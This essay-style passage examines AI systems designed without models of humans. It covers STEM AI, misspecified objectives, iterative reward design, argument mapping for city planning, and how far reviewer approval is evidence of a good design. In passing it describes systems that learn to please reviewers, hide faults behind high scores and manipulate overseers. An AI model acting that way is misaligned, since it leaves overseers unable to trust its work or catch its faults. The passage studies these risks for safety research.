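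The predictor never trained on natural data, yet it improved steadily at predicting text, images, speech and melodies. Its error followed the curve

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that more computation does not lower. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling of the computation would remove about 7% of the gap between the error and the floor.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by separating two kinds of information. Universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, appears in many kinds of data, and a system can learn it from programs. Contingent information is the facts of a particular world, which a system must learn from that world. The 70 degrees in Simon's heating example is contingent, so no amount of practice on random programs would produce it.

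A larger system of this kind might still learn about people from text its users gave it, if it could learn from its input as the experiment's predictor did. Given enough examples of a new rule, such as how to reverse a string, the predictor got almost every case right. Nobody yet knows how well the method scales, because the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. The researchers also used some web text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate, so real-world data had a slight influence on the networks.

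Investors have funded an attempt to build a much more capable system that learns without human data. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence by trial-and-error learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who work for one of the investors, promise "No pre-training. No imitation," but they are describing an aim rather than a result.

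A system that learns without human data could still form human models. Huang and Lin suggest that the planned system could rediscover language. It would learn about people if it did so by interacting with them, but if it interacted only with copies of itself, it might develop a language that no one else speaks.

Where a system learns therefore matters. A simulator can leave people out, but only if its designers understand the subject well enough to simulate it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed doubt that a system can learn enough in a simulator to go very far. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its picture of the world. If they are right, the most capable systems of this type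 will have to learn in the real world, where there are people. The hypothesis is a much stronger objection to simulating a city than to simulating a steel bracket.

### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI, short for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a powerful model only on abstract problems from these subjects, and examine its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure it was not modelling anything else. As with other systems without human models, the hope is that it would be less able to trick people.

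The inspection matters because restricting the training problems may not be enough to stop a model from learning about people. Physics textbooks use examples chosen to suit human readers, and a capable model might infer from such choices that it has readers, and something about what they find convincing. Hubinger also pointed out that a model that only considers scientific problems could still build another model that considers other things. A system that pursued its own goals would also have a reason to learn about people, since they control the electricity and the computers. The safety benefit is therefore most plausible for systems that are only moderately more capable than humans and have little opportunity to gather new information.

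The nearest existing systems each do one job. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures. It does not need information about what biologists approve of. But Hubinger's proposal requires a model that can reason about science in general. People learn to do that partly from teachers and books, and it may be much harder to learn from the problems alone.

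### Are there enough suitable tasks?

One could object that the suitable tasks are too few to matter. Teachers, nurses, managers, lawyers and shop assistants spend most of their day dealing with people, and the house and the transit network do badly on several of the six questions. If a system without human models can only prove theorems and pack spheres, hardly anyone will want one.

The number of tasks is a poor measure of their value, however. The development of the ammonia process depended heavily on the search for a catalyst, and by common estimates the fertiliser it produces helps feed roughly half of humanity. Two of AlphaFold's developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A better battery or a cheaper way to remove salt from seawater would also affect billions of people, and engineers can state much of what they need in terms of energy, cost and lifetime. Hubinger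 made the same point about protein folding and nanotechnology.

Competition is a more serious problem, because a company that wants a factor or a proof will use whatever works best, and in 2026 that is usually a general model that learned from human text. Weis, for example, used Claude to factor RSA-896, although factoring needs no information about people. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold and PackingStar are exceptions. Elsewhere, the case for a system without human models has to rest on safety, including the argument that people can check its work more independently. The safety benefit would have to be large enough to justify using a weaker or more expensive system.

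Hubinger also objected that a STEM AI could not help align other AI systems with human values, because it would know nothing about those values. It might even make things worse by speeding up technology, including AI development, without improving anyone's understanding of how to make AI safe. This is a strong objection to relying on STEM AI alone, but a weaker one to using it for the parts of safety work that are ordinary mathematics. For instance, a solver needs the code and a precise statement of the property to prove that an operating system never lets one program read another's memory, but it doesn't need a theory of what users want.

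A system without human models could do parts of many jobs that it could not do as a whole. It could calculate the heat loss for Simon's architect. For a transit authority, it could find the cheapest tunnel lining for a given soil and the smallest number of vehicles that can run a given timetable. It could not write the timetable, because that requires a decision about the nurses' night bus.

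## Can people supply the judgment from outside while the system solves?

People could make the decisions that a system without models of people cannot, such as whether the nurses get a night bus, and leave the rest to the system. They could fix the success criterion once, before the system starts, or revise it each time the system makes a proposal. Fixing it once works for a tunnel lining but not for a whole transit network. Revising it works better for the network, but it takes people a lot of time, and every revision gives the system a little information about them.

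### Fixing the criterion once

Suppose a city has settled how many passenger-minutes a displaced household is worth, as in the earlier transit sum, and has set a budget and a list of places that need a station. The system returns the plan with the best score, and its main line runs under a cemetery. Nobody had decided whether trains may run beneath graves, because no earlier plan had gone near any. The city can add a rule about cemeteries, but the next plan may raise another question nobody has decided, such as whether a street market can be closed for four years of digging.

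This arrangement fails because of the first of Rittel and Webber's ten properties, that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. To write a complete criterion beforehand, the city would have to anticipate every plan the system might propose. Without an agreed judge, residents can also keep objecting to the city's criterion. A city with enough authority could impose one anyway, but no amount of authority would let it list every question the plans will raise.

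Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show mathematically what an omission can cost. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them, while all of them compete for limited resources. One example is a website that recommends content. Its total value is

U = a + b + c + d,

where a is advertising revenue, b is the quality of users' engagement, c is the diversity of the content and d is the well-being of the community. Because attention and space are limited, a² + b² + c² + d² cannot exceed 100. Suppose that each attribute starts at 5, which uses up the whole 100 and gives U = 20. A machine that maximises only a + b will take everything it can from c and d. With those at 0, a and b reach about 7.1 each. The machine's own score has risen from 10 to 14.1, and the true value has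 fallen from 20 to 14.1.

The loss stops there because the machine's score cannot rise further. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in other cases the loss can become arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can get bad enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. Their theorem concerns a machine that keeps changing the world indefinitely. A city that reviews a drawing before digging is in less danger, because it can reject the drawing.

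Officials may not feel free to reject it, though. Rittel's 1987 conference paper *The Reasoning of Designers* describes planners' fondness for *Sachzwang*, a German word for facts that seem to leave no choice. In one example, a planner sets out to provide a freeway because 58% of the population want one. The hidden premise is that a planner should give everyone what the majority wants, which no survey can establish. Officials can easily use an optimiser's score in the same way.

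### Revising it after each proposal

People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can define a good one. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) makes this point about reward functions, which score a machine's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. Likewise, residents who would not have thought to mention graves will notice them on a map.

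Revision also helps in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new objective or switches it off. If each objective covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, the person's situation keeps improving until too many attributes matter equally. This works only if the machine does not waste resources, does not obstruct the revisions and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A wasteful machine could wreck an attribute its objective omits for a tiny gain in its score, so the person could rule out a loss only by switching it off at once.

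The proof assumes one person with settled values who knows which attributes matter most. That roughly describes the client for a house. The proof does not cover the freeway dispute, where the commuters and the families would want to give the machine different objectives at every interval.

Researchers who train machines by trial and error already revise their criteria repeatedly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on researchers' accounts of how they designed the reward functions in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the functions by hand until the software drove satisfactorily. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model uses the results to revise the function. Extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because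 the model mostly changed the weights of things it was already rewarding.

High scores could also hide bad behaviour. In a simulated care task, one robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the researchers rated videos of the robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. Two raters are very few, but the itch example shows a limit of revision that would remain with more raters. Force is hard to see on a video, so someone who only watched the robot might have had no reason to change its reward function.

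For a city, the main constraint is people's time. If a committee of 12 residents meets every two weeks and spends two hours on one proposal each time, reviewing 20 proposals takes about nine months and 480 hours of the residents' time. A system that needs an hour to draw up each proposal would work for only 20 hours, so a faster one would hardly shorten the process.

Coordination adds to the work. A new rule about cemeteries can upset an earlier compromise about stations, much as larger windows can overload the boiler in Simon's example of designing a house. Committee members who change their criteria as they go, like the graders in the EvalGen study, may have to return to plans they have already rejected. They also have no stopping rule, and revisions are easy only while the plan is still on paper.

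### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber wanted a "second generation" of systems analysis, in which participants gradually form a picture of the problem and the solution by arguing about them. In the 1971 lecture, Rittel gave two reasons for involving the people a plan will affect. First, they often know the most about it, and their knowledge is spread among many of them. He called this a "symmetry of ignorance", because nobody knows better just because they have a degree or a high position. Second, people resent having plans imposed on them. Rittel said that residents had revolted against American urban renewal projects however nice the buildings were.

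The symmetry is an exaggeration if taken literally, because an engineer knows better than most residents whether a tunnel will flood. It is more convincing for questions about how a station would affect a particular street.

Rittel expected only modest gains from argument. Residents who explain their verdicts on a plan may understand each other and still disagree. But they will probably forget less, doubt their own plans more and spend their time on the questions that divide them most. Residents who leave some decisions to a planner can also check how the planner made them. In *The Reasoning of Designers*, Rittel acknowledged that deliberation ends in a judgment that people may base on the arguments but cannot derive from them. The city therefore still needs a council or a vote to end the discussion.

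### Recording the argument

In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS), a method for keeping track of such discussions. The paper's abstract (reproduced by CogNexus Institute) mentions three hand-operated versions that government agencies were trying out.

An issue is a question under discussion, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Noble and Rittel (1988), in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design*, explain that an argument can also respond to another argument, and that the discussion raises new issues, which people treat in the same way. The record for the night bus might begin like this:

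| Entry | Type | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue | Should a bus serve the hospital after midnight? | |
| 2 | Position | Yes | Answers 1 |
| 3 | Position | No | Answers 1 |
| 4 | Argument | Nurses who finish at 1 a.m. have no other way home | Supports 2 |
| 5 | Argument | The bus would wake people along the route | Opposes 2 |
| 6 | Argument | An electric bus is too quiet to wake anyone | Opposes 5 |
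| 7 | Question of fact | How loud is the bus at a bedroom window? | Bears on 6 |
| 8 | Issue | Which streets should the bus use? | Arises from 5 |

If someone measures the noise and finds that the bus is loud, entry 6 fails and the objection in entry 5 stands again. A resident who joins late can follow the links to see why the noise matters, but the links do not show whether a nurse's journey home is worth more than a neighbour's sleep.

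A system without human models could contribute to parts of this record. In *The Reasoning of Designers*, Rittel lists five questions for a designer who is unsure about a measure: will it work, are its prerequisites available, will it have undesirable side effects, do its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, and is there a better way to do the same thing? One prerequisite for the bus is enough vehicles. If a round trip takes T minutes, including the driver's break, and a bus leaves every H minutes, the route needs T/H buses, rounded up. For an 80-minute round trip, a bus every 40 minutes requires two vehicles, and a bus every 30 minutes requires three.

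The system could also calculate the noise at each window and look for a quieter route. It could not predict how many nurses would use the bus, and only people can decide whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. If they agree on a limit of 45 decibels, they can give the system that number without explaining how they reached it.

IBIS was disappointing in practice. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, report that the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies piloted it between 1970 and 1980, but none of the pilots led to regular use. One fault was that IBIS could not record how the answer to one issue depends on another. In a kitchen, for example, moving a window may reopen the question of where to put the sink. IBIS also left out questions that nobody disputes, such as the size of the family, even though the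 answers affect the rest of the design.

Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, developed a version that included both, but keeping the record was still a lot of work. A physician the researchers hired full time produced the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health policy in 11 weeks. The record was the product in that case, but people who wanted to design something else often found that the effort outweighed the immediate benefit. Students designing a shopping centre recorded their reasons until they began to draw the buildings in detail, and then their teacher could hardly get them to continue. That was a bad time to stop, because designers often change their idea of the problem while they draw. A language model could probably do much of the recording today, but it would bring in a great deal of information about people.

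### Is approval good evidence?

However people organise their judgments, they need to know how far to trust a design that looks good to them. *Thoughts on Human Models* imagines an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting figures and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that these results are better evidence if the system has no human model, because the reviewers' judgment is then a more independent check. They compare this to an exam, where a good mark is better evidence of what a student knows if the student studied the subject rather than past exam papers.

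Suppose the system produces 1,000 designs, of which 10% are good. Reviewers think that 90% of the good designs look good, and so do 5% of the bad ones. They therefore approve 90 good designs and 45 bad ones, and the chance that an approved design is good is

90 / (90 + 45) = 67%.

Now suppose the system has learned to please the reviewers, so that 60% of its bad designs look good. The reviewers approve the same 90 good designs but 540 bad ones, and the chance falls to

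90 / (90 + 540) = 14%.

The figures are illustrative and assume that both systems produce the same share of good designs. A system that understands passengers might produce more. But if 60% of its bad designs look good, about 57% of all its designs would have to be good for approval to be as strong evidence of a good design as it was for the first system. Independence is also never complete. If the reviewers forgot the night bus when they wrote the brief, they may forget it again when they review the design, whatever the system knows about them.

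The transit network is an awkward example because, as Kumar and Garrabrant recognise, it is hard to specify a network for people without modelling them at all. Engineers can check a steel bracket mostly with a stress test, so how the design looks matters less. Their argument is strongest for a problem like ventilating a long tunnel, where success depends mainly on physics but engineers have no complete test and must rely partly on their own review.

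Reviewers who reject a design can ask the system for another, but their rejections do not change the system, so the next design is no more likely to please them. In the first example, they would look at about seven designs on average before approving one, and the approved design would still be good 67% of the time.

Adjusting the system after each rejection is riskier, because some adjustments improve the designs and others only make the faults harder to see. If the adjustments double the share of good designs to 20% and change nothing else, an approved design is good 82% of the time. If they also raise the share of bad designs that look good from 5% to 30%, that figure falls to 43%. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that this can happen even without human models, but they worry more about a system that uses a human model while it searches for a design, because the pressure to please reviewers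 is then stronger and more frequent.

### How much does feedback reveal?

A reviewer who chooses one of eight designs gives the system at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, as much as three answers to yes-or-no questions. Twenty rounds give at most 60 bits, or fewer if the system could have predicted some of the choices. The word "privacy" takes 56 bits in an ordinary text file, so 60 bits cannot contain a detailed description of human psychology.

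The reviewer's choices can, however, select one human model from a system that already has many. Sixty bits can distinguish about 10^18 possibilities, so a system that had learned from human writing could use the choices to infer what sort of reviewer made them, while a system without human models might learn only that the reviewer prefers short tunnels.

The content of the bits matters more than their number. The system can learn where residents want their stations without getting better at deceiving them. But a single bit could do harm if it revealed that the reviewers never check the ventilation drawings.

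By Shannon's 1951 estimate of roughly one bit per letter, a 100-word written comment carries about 500 bits, more than eight times as much as the twenty choices. A company that pools twenty choices from each of a million customers has up to 60 million bits. A city can limit the problem by sending back numbers instead of explanations and by erasing what the system has learned before the next project, but the erasing also removes whatever the system had learned about making better designs.

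### The exchange between Garrabrant and Shah

In a February 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant gave a different main reason for avoiding human models than in the 2019 essay. If a system is supposed to think only about physics, inspectors can treat any sign that it is thinking about people as a warning. Garrabrant thought inspection would be much harder if the system were supposed to model people, because inspectors would have to distinguish harmless modelling from manipulation.

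Shah agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but he expected oversight to work better than Garrabrant did. He first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who provides the feedback. On this view, a system that people train to do physics would learn little about them, while one that sells things would learn a lot.

Garrabrant replied that in many safety proposals, people oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces. The results of a physics problem can be largely independent of people, but nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is free of human judgment. A system trained on people's verdicts about its reasoning therefore also learns about the people. Shah accepted this and said he had begun with a stronger claim. He guessed that such oversight might give a physics system ten times as much information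 about people, a number he admitted making up, but would give a sales system only about 1% more.

This is also a serious objection to avoiding human models. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system may find good answers in ways that nobody understands or would accept. Developers who avoid teaching it about people give up one way of making it safe. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk and thought researchers should study both approaches because the two risks differ in kind. Shah still would not have put resources into systems without human models, because he thought the usual approach was far more likely to work.

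How much this matters depends on the task. Engineers can judge a tunnel lining by testing it, so they have less need to reward the system for reasoning they like. For a tunnel's ventilation, their tests are incomplete, so they might also want to read the system's reasoning. Reading it teaches the system nothing as long as they don't train it on their verdicts. But if they scrap every system whose reasoning they dislike and build another, they may eventually select one whose reasoning merely looks good to them.
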